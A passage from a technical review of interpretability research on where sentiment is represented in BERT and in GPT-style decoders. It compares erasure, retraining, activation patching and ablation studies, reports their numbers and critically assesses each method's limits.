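In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran the original test of this kind on BERT. They used INLP to remove linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, from BERT-base and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Sentiment was not among the six properties, but the same design can be used to test it.

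In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94.1 per cent of the time before any erasure. Erasing fine-grained part-of-speech information from the last layer reduced this to 12.3 per cent. A probe detected the starts of phrases with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for guessing, but erasing this information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much erasing the property harmed word prediction.

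Any large change to the activations can harm a model, so the study included two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. For fine-grained parts of speech, INLP had removed 585 directions. Removing 585 random ones reduced accuracy to 56.5 per cent, so a good part of the damage was unrelated to grammar. The second control gives the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrains the final layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss.

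Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six tests with all three methods. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in per cent after each removal, with the random control in brackets. Accuracy without any removal was 94.12 per cent.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
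|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations (41 classes) | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Fine parts of speech (45 classes) | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Coarse parts of speech (12 classes) | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal in two of the three tests, so those two tests cannot show whether BERT uses the property. One of them covered fine-grained parts of speech, where the original study had found a clear effect. In the replication, INLP needed more rounds and removed 765 directions instead of 585, so the random control did correspondingly more harm. Mean projection and LEACE removed only one direction per class. Removing that few directions at random hardly mattered, so the drop from 94 to 71 per cent is much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech when it predicts words.

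INLP also changed the direction of the activations more than mean projection or LEACE did. For the two properties with the most classes, the average cosine similarity between a vector before and after INLP was 0.31 and 0.37, where 1 means no change of direction. It stayed at 0.80 or above for mean projection and 0.89 or above for LEACE. All these figures come from a single run.

INLP would probably do less collateral damage when removing sentiment, because sentiment has only two classes. The phrase boundaries in the original study were also binary. INLP removed 36 directions for phrase starts and 22 for phrase ends, and removing as many random directions lowered performance by at most a quarter of a percentage point. This inference rests on two properties, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not retest because the data were unavailable. Still, a good INLP result on sentiment would deserve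 more trust than one on 45 parts of speech, provided it came with a random control.

### What erasure can say about layers

Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from earlier layers and then ran BERT's remaining layers. Removing coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for removal in the upper layers. So BERT restored much of the linearly readable information if it had enough layers left. It could draw on the nonlinear traces that INLP leaves, or on words that reveal each other's grammatical role.

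Erasure, like patching, is therefore biased toward late layers. The bias is strongest at the input to a linear sentiment classifier, where a single direction determines the label by construction. Erasing that direction impairs classification even if the model only counts opinion words.

The preference does not explain every result, though. With the word visible, removing coarse parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, where accuracy fell by 41 points. When the researchers hid the word behind a [MASK] token, the damage was greatest around layer 3 and at layer 12. The peak at layer 3 cannot be a side effect of having few layers left for repair. In the visible-word setting, a probe could predict parts of speech from every layer with over 80 per cent accuracy, so the probe alone would not have singled out layer 11.

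The study left BERT's special tokens, including [CLS], unaltered. This makes sense for word prediction, because the prediction comes from the word's own position, but a sentiment classifier takes its label from [CLS]. If [CLS] already contains the sentiment of a review by layer 8, erasing sentiment from the words at that layer will have little effect on the label, and one might wrongly conclude that the layer is irrelevant. A test of sentiment would have to erase it from the words and from [CLS] separately, with a direction fitted for each.

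### Erasing sentiment from BERT-base

In an appendix to *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) used LEACE to erase three concepts from BERT-base, namely sentiment, negation and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). The sentiment labels came from SST-2. As a control, Billa removed a matching amount of the activations in random directions.

The measure was the distance between minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in little besides the concept:

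$$\Delta=\frac{\text{distance before erasure}-\text{distance after erasure}}{\text{distance before erasure}}$$

| Concept erased | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Random control for sentiment | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| Negation | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Entailment | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.039 | 0.031 |

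Erasing sentiment at layer 9 brought the two members of a pair about 7 per cent closer together, while random erasure did not. The direction LEACE found carries part of the difference between a positive input and its negative counterpart at all four depths in the table, and more of it in the upper half of the network.

The value 0.072 is based on distances between activations and was computed without a classifier, so it does not represent a loss of 7.2 points in classification accuracy. Billa takes a positive value to mean that the erased direction carried behaviourally relevant information, but the measure cannot establish this, because the distance between activations can shrink without any change in the model's behaviour.

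If LEACE acted as a simple orthogonal projection, a 7.2 per cent shorter distance would mean that the erased direction had accounted for $1-0.928^2$, or about 14 per cent, of the squared distance. The same calculation gives 5 per cent at layer 3. The remaining 86 or 95 per cent is not necessarily sentiment that escaped erasure, because "brilliant" and "terrible" also differ in ways unrelated to sentiment, and BERT has to represent those differences too. A small share is therefore compatible with sentiment lying entirely along one direction, or with a distributed code of which one direction captures a small part.

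The comparison between layers is somewhat more informative, but the appendix gives no error estimates. The difference between 0.072 at layer 9 and 0.068 at layer 11 is too small to show that sentiment peaks at layer 9. The value for negation kept rising between those layers, from 0.068 to 0.099. This would be interesting if the increase is real, because a model has to combine negation with opinion words to interpret "not bad" correctly.

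Billa also ran behavioural tests of whether each erasure affected its own concept and spared the others, and eight of eleven checks passed. One failure came from a task that BERT found too easy for erasure to show any harm. Another came from a test in which erasing negation improved results at some layers but reduced accuracy from 59 to 45.7 per cent at layer 6. Billa presents the whole erasure analysis as supporting evidence rather than as one of the paper's contributions, which seems right.

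### Which layers fine-tuning changes

The erasure result describes BERT's activations, while the main part of Billa's paper examines how training changes activations. It covers 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models. For each run, Billa compared activations at seven depths before and after training, using a fixed set of 290 inputs. The main measure, Procrustes distance, is the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible, so rotation alone doesn't count as a change.

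In 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training methods, the change grew towards the output. How steeply it grew depended on the architecture. By a second similarity measure, the last layer of BERT-base accounted for 41 per cent of the change summed over the seven depths, and the three shallowest depths together accounted for less than 9 per cent. In GPT-2 medium, a decoder, the last layer accounted for 98 per cent. The change seems to be spread over several upper layers in encoders, whereas in GPT-2 it is almost entirely in the last layer.

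There is an unexciting explanation for this pattern. Training sends its corrections backwards from the output, so later layers may change more simply because they receive larger updates. Billa tested this by rescaling every update so that each layer's weights *W* moved by the same proportion at each step:

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}=0.001$$

The pattern persisted in BERT-base, where the slope of change against depth went from 0.265 to 0.238 when the model was trained to predict masked words, and from 0.546 to 0.668 when it was trained to pull two versions of the same sentence together and push other sentences away. In Pythia-160m, a small decoder, the slope disappeared or reversed on three of the four tasks and nearly disappeared on the fourth. Unequal update sizes therefore explain much of the pattern in some models, but little of it in BERT.

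None of the training tasks was sentiment classification. The closest in form was next-sentence prediction, in which BERT decides from [CLS] whether one sentence follows another. It produced the steepest profile of any task in BERT-base, and training only the top layer brought the loss within 5 per cent of that from training the whole model. But BERT already has an output layer for this task from its original training, and Billa thinks that this layer absorbed much of the adaptation. A new sentiment classifier must be trained from scratch, and on Araci's financial data, retraining only the last block and the classifier did worse than retraining the whole model.

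These findings limit what we can infer from the erasure numbers about a working sentiment classifier. Erasing sentiment had its largest effects at layers 9 and 11, which are in the part of BERT that fine-tuning changes most. A sentiment direction fitted to the original BERT may no longer be the right one after training on reviews, and its share of the distance between pairs may be much larger or smaller. The values for layers 3 and 6 probably carry over better.

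### Retraining BERT to forget adjectives

In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) measured how removing a concept from BERT affects a sentiment classifier. They continued BERT's training until its representations no longer revealed the concept, rather than projecting it out of the activations. One of the concepts they removed was adjectives, which carry much of the opinion in a review.

The retraining combines four losses:

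$$L=L_{\text{masked words}}+L_{\text{next sentence}}+L_{\text{control}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{adjective}}$$

Small classifiers on top of BERT are trained to minimise their own losses. The adjective classifier predicts whether a masked word is an adjective. Because of the minus sign, BERT's weights are updated to make this classifier fail. The control term does the reverse for concepts that might be mixed up with adjectives. Here it trains BERT to keep identifying all the other parts of speech, so that it doesn't lose information about adjectives by losing all grammatical information.

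The researchers then trained one sentiment classifier on ordinary BERT and another on the retrained version, and compared the two on a test set of *n* reviews:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{\text{label}}\big|P_{\text{forgetful}}(\text{label}\mid x_i)-P_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{label}\mid x_i)\big|$$

If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the probability of "negative" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the review contributes 0.6. The formula uses absolute values, so it measures the size of the effect but not whether forgetting adjectives makes predictions more positive or more negative. Any incidental difference between the two classifiers also adds to the total.

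To check the estimate against something closer to the truth, Feder and colleagues deleted every adjective from the reviews, so that "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table", and recorded how the ordinary classifier's probabilities changed. They also left out selected reviews to vary the correlation between a review's share of adjectives and its label. The correlation was 0.06 in one version of the data, 0.40 in another and 0.76 in the most extreme, where a classifier could do well just by counting adjectives.

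They conclude that the retrained model can estimate a concept's true causal effect on a classifier. They also report that INLP tends to overestimate such effects, because it lacks an equivalent of the control term and also removes correlated concepts. This problem is separate from the collateral damage in amnesic probing. Switching to LEACE repairs that damage but still removes correlated concepts, because LEACE removes whatever varies with the label on average.

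Ground truth is harder to establish for adjectives. Deleting them from "The film was not bad at all" leaves "The film was not at all", which is ungrammatical, and a classifier may react more to the broken grammar than to the missing opinion. The researchers acknowledge that deletion may not always keep a sentence grammatical. They had firmer ground truth for gender and race because they generated those sentences from templates, so they could swap "Sara" for "Dan", change the pronouns to match, and leave everything else the same. The classifier's task on that dataset was to identify a person's mood, and some versions paired female names mostly with joy, which gave the classifier a shortcut of known strength.

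The method can't show where sentiment sits in BERT. The retraining can alter any weight in any layer, so a large effect shows only that the classifier depends on adjectives somewhere. The method also can't distinguish a concept from a heuristic. A model that counts opinion words will perform worse if it can no longer recognise "bad", and so will a model that correctly works out the meaning of "not bad".

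### Swapping activations to test a hypothesis about meaning

Swapping can make that distinction if the researcher states in advance what the swapped activation is supposed to represent. Geiger and colleagues call this form of activation patching an interchange intervention.

Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that a certain location holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but overwrites that location with its activation from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer for either input. The hypothesis holds in full only if such predictions are correct for every pair of inputs, so a location that merely correlates with the sum would fail the test.

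They applied this to BERT on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Their sentences combine quantifiers, negation and modifiers. For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread". A simple logical procedure solves the task by working up a tree, relating the nouns, then the noun phrases, then the verb phrases with their negation, and finally the whole sentences. They searched BERT for activations that might correspond to the intermediate results of simplified versions of this procedure, and tested each candidate by swapping.

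BERT partly passed, in that some of its activations behaved like the intermediate results of the logical procedure, while a weaker recurrent network trained on the same data showed no such structure. BERT also labelled 88.5 per cent of the test examples correctly, compared with 46.3 per cent for the recurrent network. This is an example of successful localisation in an encoder, because specific activations were assigned a meaning and the outputs changed as that meaning predicted. It shows that BERT can learn to store the result of a composition such as negation in an identifiable place.

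A version for sentiment could use the sentence "The film was not bad". Suppose we want to know what BERT holds at the position of "bad" after some layer. One possibility is the polarity of the word, which is negative. Another is the sentiment of the phrase "not bad", which is positive. We copy in the activation from the same position in another sentence, with "so" as filler to keep the number of tokens equal, and look at the label:

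| Activation copied from | Predicted label if it holds the word's polarity | Predicted label if it holds the phrase's sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "The film was so good" | Negative, as for "not good" | Positive |
| "The film was so bad" | Positive, no change | Negative |
| "The film was not good" | Negative | Negative |

The first two sources distinguish the hypotheses because they give opposite predictions. The third does not, although a pair such as "not bad" and "not good" is the obvious choice for ordinary patching. In the early layers, results at the position of "bad" will presumably match the middle column. If they switched to the right-hand column at layer 5, that would be good evidence that BERT combines "not" with "bad" around that layer. If they never switched, BERT might combine the words at another position, such as "not" or [CLS], or it might only add up cues. The test would then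 have to be repeated at those positions. Passing it at [CLS] in the last layer would not be evidence either way, because the classifier reads the label there.

Success on inference does not make success on sentiment likely. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to give the relation between every pair of matching phrases, as well as between whole sentences, which may have led it to keep intermediate results. The phrase labels in SST would allow similar training for sentiment, but sentiment classifiers usually learn from whole reviews. The inference data also left little room for shortcuts, since a model that ignored word order got 54 per cent of it right. On IMDb, a model that does little more than count words gets 89 per cent, so learning how "not" and "bad" combine would improve a sentiment classifier much less.

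## Patching and ablating sentiment in GPT-style models

Researchers working on decoders have changed an internal sentiment value and checked whether the model's classification of a review changed with it, which the BERT studies did not do. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did this most thoroughly in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, an earlier preprint of their 2024 paper that reports largely the same experiments. The main models were GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of openly available decoders. They had not been fine-tuned for sentiment, so they classified reviews by predicting the next word.

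### Five ways to fit a direction

To find a sentiment direction, Tigges and colleagues used a template to write prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb are either both positive or both negative, so a sensible next word is "great" in the first case and "terrible" in the second. They recorded the residual stream at the adjective's position for 55 adjectives, and held back 30 other adjectives and all the verbs for testing.

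Two of their fitting methods are also used in probing and erasure. One takes the weights of a logistic regression, and the other takes the difference between the average positive and the average negative activation. Two others use no labels. K-means divides the activations into two clusters and takes the line between their centres, while principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations vary most. These two methods can find sentiment only if it is the most prominent difference between the adjectives.

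Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead looks for the direction with the most influence on the output. It relies on directional patching. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the activations at the same position in a positive and a negative prompt. The patch changes $h_B$ only along a unit vector *d*:

$$h_B' = h_B + \big((h_A-h_B)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

DAS makes such swaps both ways and adjusts *d* by gradient descent so that the swaps move the logit difference as far as possible towards the other prompt's answer.

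In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues therefore describe the five as noisy approximations of a single direction. But a cosine of 0.73 is still an angle of 43 degrees, and the methods agreed less in some of the models added for the published version. The single-direction description fits GPT-2 and Pythia better than decoders in general. In StableLM-3B, the cosine between the DAS and k-means directions was 0.295, an angle of 73 degrees.

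The direction generalises to words that were not used to fit it. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the two k-means clusters separated unseen adjectives and verbs by sentiment without error. They were less accurate on adverbs. In sentences about a traveller who walks somewhere in a cheerful or gloomy manner, accuracy was no better than chance at layer 0 and reached 84 per cent at layer 6. A direction fitted to the English adjectives also distinguished positive from negative words in the French text of *Harry Potter*, but only in the intermediate layers of the larger Pythia models. The evidence for this French result is a visual check of a few paragraphs.

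In a more systematic test, Tigges and colleagues took the tokens in ordinary web text with the most extreme values on the sentiment direction and asked GPT-4 to classify them. For GPT-2 small, the preprint reports 78 to 89 per cent agreement, depending on the method used to fit the direction, and the published version reports 81 to 91 per cent. However, the published version lists the same five figures for Pythia-2.8b, so one of the two sets is probably mislabelled.

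### Flipping the answer along one direction

The causal test used directional patching on prompts that were not used in the fitting. For natural text, Tigges and colleagues dropped the 17 per cent of SST phrases that Pythia-1.4b did not label correctly, then formed 460 pairs of phrases with equal length and opposite sentiment from the rest. They swapped the sentiment value between the two phrases in each pair at one layer, and reported the best layer for each method.

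| Method | Cosine with DAS (GPT-2 small) | Toy prompts flipped | SST pairs flipped | Average shift on SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1.00 | 100.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| Mean difference | 0.87 | 81.8% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| PCA | 0.80 | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| K-means | 0.73 | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

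The last three columns are for Pythia-1.4b. A shift of 100 per cent means the logit difference changed sign and kept its size, so a shift of 50 per cent brings it to zero. The toy percentages are all multiples of 1/22, so the perfect score may come from as few as 22 cases.

Patching along a direction learned from a few dozen adjectives reversed Pythia's prediction on more than half of the pairs of natural phrases, which is strong evidence that the model causally uses that direction. The other methods look much weaker, but geometry explains a good part of the gap. Suppose the two phrases differ along *d*, and we patch along *d′*, at cosine *c* to it. The projection onto *d′* captures a share *c* of the difference, and only a share *c* of that movement lies along *d*, so the patch transfers $c^2$ of the difference. For logistic regression, $c^2$ is about 0.76, and its average shift on SST was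 66 per cent of the shift from DAS, though the comparison is rough because the cosines come from a different model. The prediction flips only when the shift passes 50 per cent, so a drop in the average from 47 per cent with DAS to 31 per cent with logistic regression eliminates most of the flips.

Because DAS optimises for an effect on the output, it might find a direction that pushes activations into a range they never normally occupy. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this risk and include the simpler methods as a check. The transfer from toy prompts to SST is also evidence against this problem, as is the finding that transfer got worse when DAS was given a second or third dimension.

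Patching worked best on SST near the middle of the network, in both GPT-2 small and the Pythia models. Tigges and colleagues argue that a direction that recorded only the polarity of single words would work best at the first or last layer, and suggest that the middle layers hold a more abstract concept. They call this speculative. The patching result doesn't distinguish a running total of opinion words from a value that reflects how the words combine, because both could lie along the same direction.

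### Negated words and the neurons that respond to them

The 27 negated examples test that distinction more directly. The value at words such as "doubt" changed from negative to positive in nearly all of them with DAS, k-means and logistic regression, but in only 89 per cent with the mean difference and 78 per cent with PCA. The median change, relative to the original value, was 107 per cent with DAS and 44 per cent with PCA. The value at "like" also changed from positive to negative in "I don't like you". A plain word count would not change these values, so GPT-2 does combine a negation with the word it applies to.

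The model seems to handle negation more by responding to particular phrases than by applying a general rule. Tigges and colleagues searched for neurons whose output points along the sentiment direction and looked at the text that activates them most. One neuron in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" after a negation. Another in layer 5 responds to negative words after contractions such as "didn't", and one in layer 6 responds to "but" after "not bad".

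They traced the "hesitate" neuron backwards by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". An attention head in layer 1 attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but doesn't if it is "always". Two heads in layer 3 and a few neurons in layer 2 also contribute to the difference. One of those neurons responds to negations such as "don't", "not" and "no".

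If these examples are typical, many narrow rules write to one shared direction, so sentiment would be localised in its representation even though its computation is distributed. GPT-2 might then handle "not bad" but fail on "Nobody could call this film bad." However, Tigges and colleagues chose the neurons from the extremes of a distribution and call the examples anecdotal. They also didn't ablate the neurons to test whether the sign flip disappears. Because their examples use common constructions, a more general mechanism could exist alongside these neurons.

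### Nine heads, and the same heads in another task

Tigges and colleagues also used path patching to look for the attention heads that carry sentiment from the words to the answer in the toy reviews. Path patching swaps only what one component passes to another and holds the rest of the model fixed. They identified nine such heads among the 144 in GPT-2 small. Head 7.5 means head 5 of layer 7, with both counts starting at 0.

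Heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 move information from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie" in the prompt. Heads 8.5 and 9.10 move it from there to the final position, where the model predicts the next word. Heads 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 move information directly from the adjective and verb to the final position, and 9.2 uses both the direct route and the one through "movie". The word "movie" has no sentiment of its own, so the model is storing information from the other words at its position.

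To measure how much of the information carried by the circuit is sentiment, they patched it at the adjective and the verb. Swapping the full activations flipped 97 per cent of the answers and shifted the logit difference by 75 per cent. Swapping only the sentiment direction flipped 58.3 per cent of the answers and shifted the logit difference by 54.8 per cent. So one direction accounts for about 73 per cent of the circuit's effect on the logit difference. This is the most specific localisation of sentiment in any of these models, with named heads, positions and a direction, but it applies to one sentence template. The search also covered attention heads much more thoroughly than MLPs.

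Three of the nine heads also appear in a study that used a different method and task. In *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026) gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is" and compared its scores for continuations such as "bad" and "good". They projected the output of each head and MLP onto the difference between the two words' output vectors to measure how far each component directly favours one word over the other.

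Heads 10.1 and 10.4 attend to "good" and make the model more likely to repeat it, which Nguyen and colleagues call a preservation mechanism. In what they call a transformation mechanism, head 7.5 attends to the label "Negative" and moves it to the final position, where the MLPs in layers 8 and 9 help turn it into a preference for "bad". The output depends on which mechanism is stronger, and successful and failed prompts begin to diverge around layer 6.

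Their negation prompts suggest a narrower description. When the prompt ends in "Negative: This movie is not", the right continuation is "good". Most of the heads then reverse their roles, and head 10.1, which hurt the answer before, now helps. It copies "good" in both cases, but doing so after "not" reverses the sentiment, so the head preserves the word rather than the sentiment.

This matters for the earlier circuit, where 10.1 and 10.4 are among the heads that read sentiment directly. Tigges and colleagues scored answer words there, such as "great" and "terrible", that are on the same list as the adjectives they used for fitting. Copying an adjective, or favouring similar words, would therefore look like reporting sentiment. This can't be the whole explanation, because a swap along the sentiment direction alone produced most of the effect. Adding "not" to the toy reviews would show how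 much of the circuit still works when copying gives the wrong answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also showed that head 7.5 has causal influence. They asked GPT-2 to rewrite SST-2 sentences with the opposite sentiment and multiplied what the head takes from the requested label by factors of up to 1,024. The share of rewrites that changed a classifier's prediction rose from under 50 to over 90 per cent, while the number of edited words changed by less than 10 per cent. In simpler prompts, reversing the contribution of head 10.1 also worked, but combining the two interventions was no better than amplifying 7.5 alone. The larger factors take the head far outside its normal range. Since 7.5 carries the requested label, the result shows where the model handles the instruction about sentiment more than where it represents the review's own sentiment. In Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B, similar circuits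 relied more on attention and less on MLPs.

### Storage at commas and names

GPT-2 small stored sentiment at the word "movie". To study this kind of storage in a harder task, Tigges and colleagues wrote stories with two characters. One "hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible" and the other loves and joins them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Adding up the opinion words doesn't help, because every story contains the same ones. The model has to match each attitude to the right character, and Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could.

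In Pythia-2.8b, the final position mostly attends to the repeated name and to "feels" near the end of the story. The heads that write to those two positions attend to the comma after "hates parties". So information about the attitude moves from the phrase to the comma, then to the person's name, and then to the answer.

To compare the phrase with the punctuation, Tigges and colleagues swapped the vectors that attention heads pass on from chosen positions ($Vh_j$ in the attention formula). They kept the attention weights fixed so that the heads could not shift attention to other positions. They first swapped the phrases while holding the commas and full stops at their old values, then only the punctuation, and then everything. The table gives the change in the logit difference.

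| Model | Phrases only | Punctuation only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −38% | −37% | −75% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −46% | −68% | −152% |
| Mistral-7b | −16% | −100% | −155% |
| Gemma-2b | −68% | −42% | −152% |
| Gemma-7b | −42% | −52% | −120% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −71% | −72% | −181% |
| Qwen-7b | −32% | −36% | −145% |

Punctuation mattered about as much as the phrases in Pythia-2.8b and both Qwen models, and far more in Mistral-7b. Only Gemma-2b clearly depended more on the phrases. In Pythia-2.8b, the separate effects of changing the phrases and the punctuation add up exactly to the effect of changing everything together. In Qwen-7b, the separate effects add up to 68 per cent, while changing everything together has an effect of 145 per cent. Over half of that joint effect therefore appears only when several positions change together, as one would expect if they hold redundant copies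 of the same information. How distributed the same task is can vary between models.

The model relies more on punctuation when the text expressing an attitude is further back. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text, such as a description of a character's hat, after each stated attitude. With nothing inserted, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the words before them. This ratio was 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. They tested no longer insertions, so their results don't show whether the ratio keeps rising in a review of several hundred words.

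### How much accuracy depends on the direction

For natural reviews, Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction in Pythia-2.8b instead of swapping it. They used SST sentences that contained a comma and were classified correctly by the model, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. They then replaced the value along the DAS direction with its average, at every token and in every layer. This stops later layers from restoring the direction, as they can in the single-layer erasure tests on BERT.

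Accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Guessing would get 50 per cent, so the share of above-chance accuracy that disappeared is

$$\frac{100-62}{100-50}=76\%$$

Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas reduced accuracy from 100 to 82 per cent, a loss of 36 per cent of the accuracy above chance (50 per cent). This 18-point loss is 47 per cent of the direction's total effect of 38 points. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

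Replacing the entire comma vector with its average lowered performance by 19 points, about as much as replacing only its value along the sentiment direction. Nearly everything at the commas that mattered for this task therefore lay along that direction. The two ablations might have affected different sentences, but the logit difference also fell by similar amounts, 17 and 18 per cent.

Because the starting accuracy is 100 per cent, an intervention can only produce errors, never correct them. This bias is small here, since intervening in the same way on random directions hardly changes any answers. A bigger limitation is that the selection removes the sentences Pythia got wrong, which probably include many with unusual negations or contrasts. The 76 per cent therefore applies only to sentences the model already classified correctly, which are perhaps the easier ones.

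The calculation also assumes balanced labels. If 60 per cent of the selected sentences were positive, a model with no sentiment information that always answered "Positive" would score 60 per cent, so a score of 62 would mean an almost complete loss. Tigges and colleagues don't mention balancing this set, but they did balance their IMDb set, which had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews that the model had classified correctly. On that set, the same ablation lowered accuracy to 57 per cent, removing 86 per cent of the above-chance accuracy. Most of the information Pythia uses to classify whole reviews therefore lies along one direction, though across many positions and layers.

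Tigges and colleagues say the remaining accuracy could come from parts of the circuit they missed, representations spread over several components, or other parts of the model compensating for the damage. A fitted direction that is slightly off would also leave some sentiment behind.

### Words early and context late?

Hatua also studied GPT-2 small, and placed word-level sentiment in layers 0 to 3 and most effects of context, such as negation and sarcasm, in layers 8 to 11. Both results depend heavily on the design of the tests.

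For the word-level test, Hatua replaced a positive word with a negative one and patched activations at that word's position. The effect was largest at layer 0, as expected for any patch at the only word that differs. Hatua also found, across 2,000 pairs, that patching sentiment words had more effect than patching other words. But before the first block, the vectors at the other positions are identical in the two sentences, so patching them at that point has no effect.

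As further evidence, Hatua reports that the word-level effect varied little between sentences in layers 0 to 3 (0.038 on average) and much more in later layers (0.356). This fits an early stage that ignores context, but it might also reflect the word's position in the sentence. In the top layers, a patch at the last word could still affect the readout, while a patch at a word in the middle would come too late to affect it.

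The context test has the opposite bias, because Hatua read the sentiment with a probe on the final layer, and the paper contains evidence that this matters. As well as negation and sarcasm, the test included plain word swaps, such as "incredible" for "abysmal". These swaps also peaked at layer 11, though the same kind of swap had peaked at layer 0 in the word-level test. A late peak that appears even when the context doesn't change can't be a sign that the layer integrates context.

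The counts are also hard to reconcile. Hatua describes 14 kinds of contextual change but counts 15 in the results. Hatua reports that 13 of these have layers 9, 10 and 11 as their three most important layers, but that seven have their strongest effect in layers 0 to 2. No change can belong to both groups, and together they add up to more than 15, so the two counts either use different measures or contain an error.

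Hatua also tests a hypothesis called "distributed processing", but predicts in the methods that effects concentrate in specific layers and in the results that they spread over many. Layers 8 to 11 account for 46 per cent of the summed effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39 per cent and layers 0 to 3 for 15 per cent. This mild concentration would support the first prediction and count against the second, but Hatua lists the hypothesis as falsified. The paper's heading therefore doesn't show whether GPT-2 distributes sentiment over its layers.

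Tigges and colleagues' findings on the same model make it less likely that negation is processed at a late stage. The neurons that respond to negated words are in layers 3 to 6, and words like "fail" and "doubt" turn positive after a few layers. GPT-2 probably combines "not" with the next word fairly early, at that word's position, and later moves the result to the end of the sentence. A probe on the final layer would mostly detect this later transfer.

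### Good news and bad news

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that models process positive and negative sentiment at different depths, whereas the studies so far treat them as two ends of one scale. The study used the small instruction-tuned decoders Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. It compared good news, such as an acceptance to a PhD programme, and bad news, such as a rejection, with the same neutral message about an email from the programme, using 100 pairs per condition.

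The measure was the average log-probability of words like "congratulations" minus that of words like "sorry". Venkatesh patched activations from the emotional message into the neutral one, layer by layer, and recorded the layer with the largest effect for each pair. The effect peaked at 14 to 27 per cent of the network's depth for bad news and at 53 to 66 per cent for good news.

The way the peak is calculated could by itself produce this asymmetry. Venkatesh defines the effect as the change in the score, and the peak as the maximum effect, without mentioning absolute values. Good news raises the score, so the maximum is at the layer where the patch works best. Bad news lowers the score, so if the calculation used signed values, the early peak for bad news marks the layers where the patch lowered the score least, which are the layers that matter least. Venkatesh also doesn't specify which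 token positions were patched in the main test, and patching all of them at once would give the same result at every layer.

Venkatesh then tried to steer the models with directions taken from the peak layers. Adding the good-news direction shifted 92 to 100 per cent of neutral prompts towards positive words, and subtracting it shifted 70 to 84 per cent towards negative ones. This fits a single sentiment axis like the one in GPT-2 and Pythia. The bad-news direction, taken from the early layers, had a reversed effect in Llama and a weak effect in the two Qwen models, as one would expect if the early layers were the wrong place to look for negative sentiment.

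Venkatesh also checked whether the models respond to the topic instead of the sentiment. In 69 to 85 per cent of cases, good news raised the score and bad news on the same topic lowered it. Venkatesh compares this with a chance level of 50 per cent, but a model that responded only to the topic would move both scores the same way and almost never pass, so the evidence against topic detection is stronger than Venkatesh claims. The models could still pass the test by detecting single words, because "accepted" and "rejected" are enough to tell the messages apart. Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" may be easy to recognise in the early layers without much context.

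### From decoders to encoders

Tigges and colleagues compare the comma in Pythia to the [CLS] token in BERT. Both tokens are neutral in themselves but accumulate sentiment from other words. Developers make [CLS] a collecting point by using it as the classifier's only input, whereas the comma's role emerged during training and is shared with full stops, names and the opinion words themselves. The comparison suggests that an encoder could gather the sentiment of a clause at its punctuation before passing it to [CLS], but the decoder experiments cannot show that this happens.

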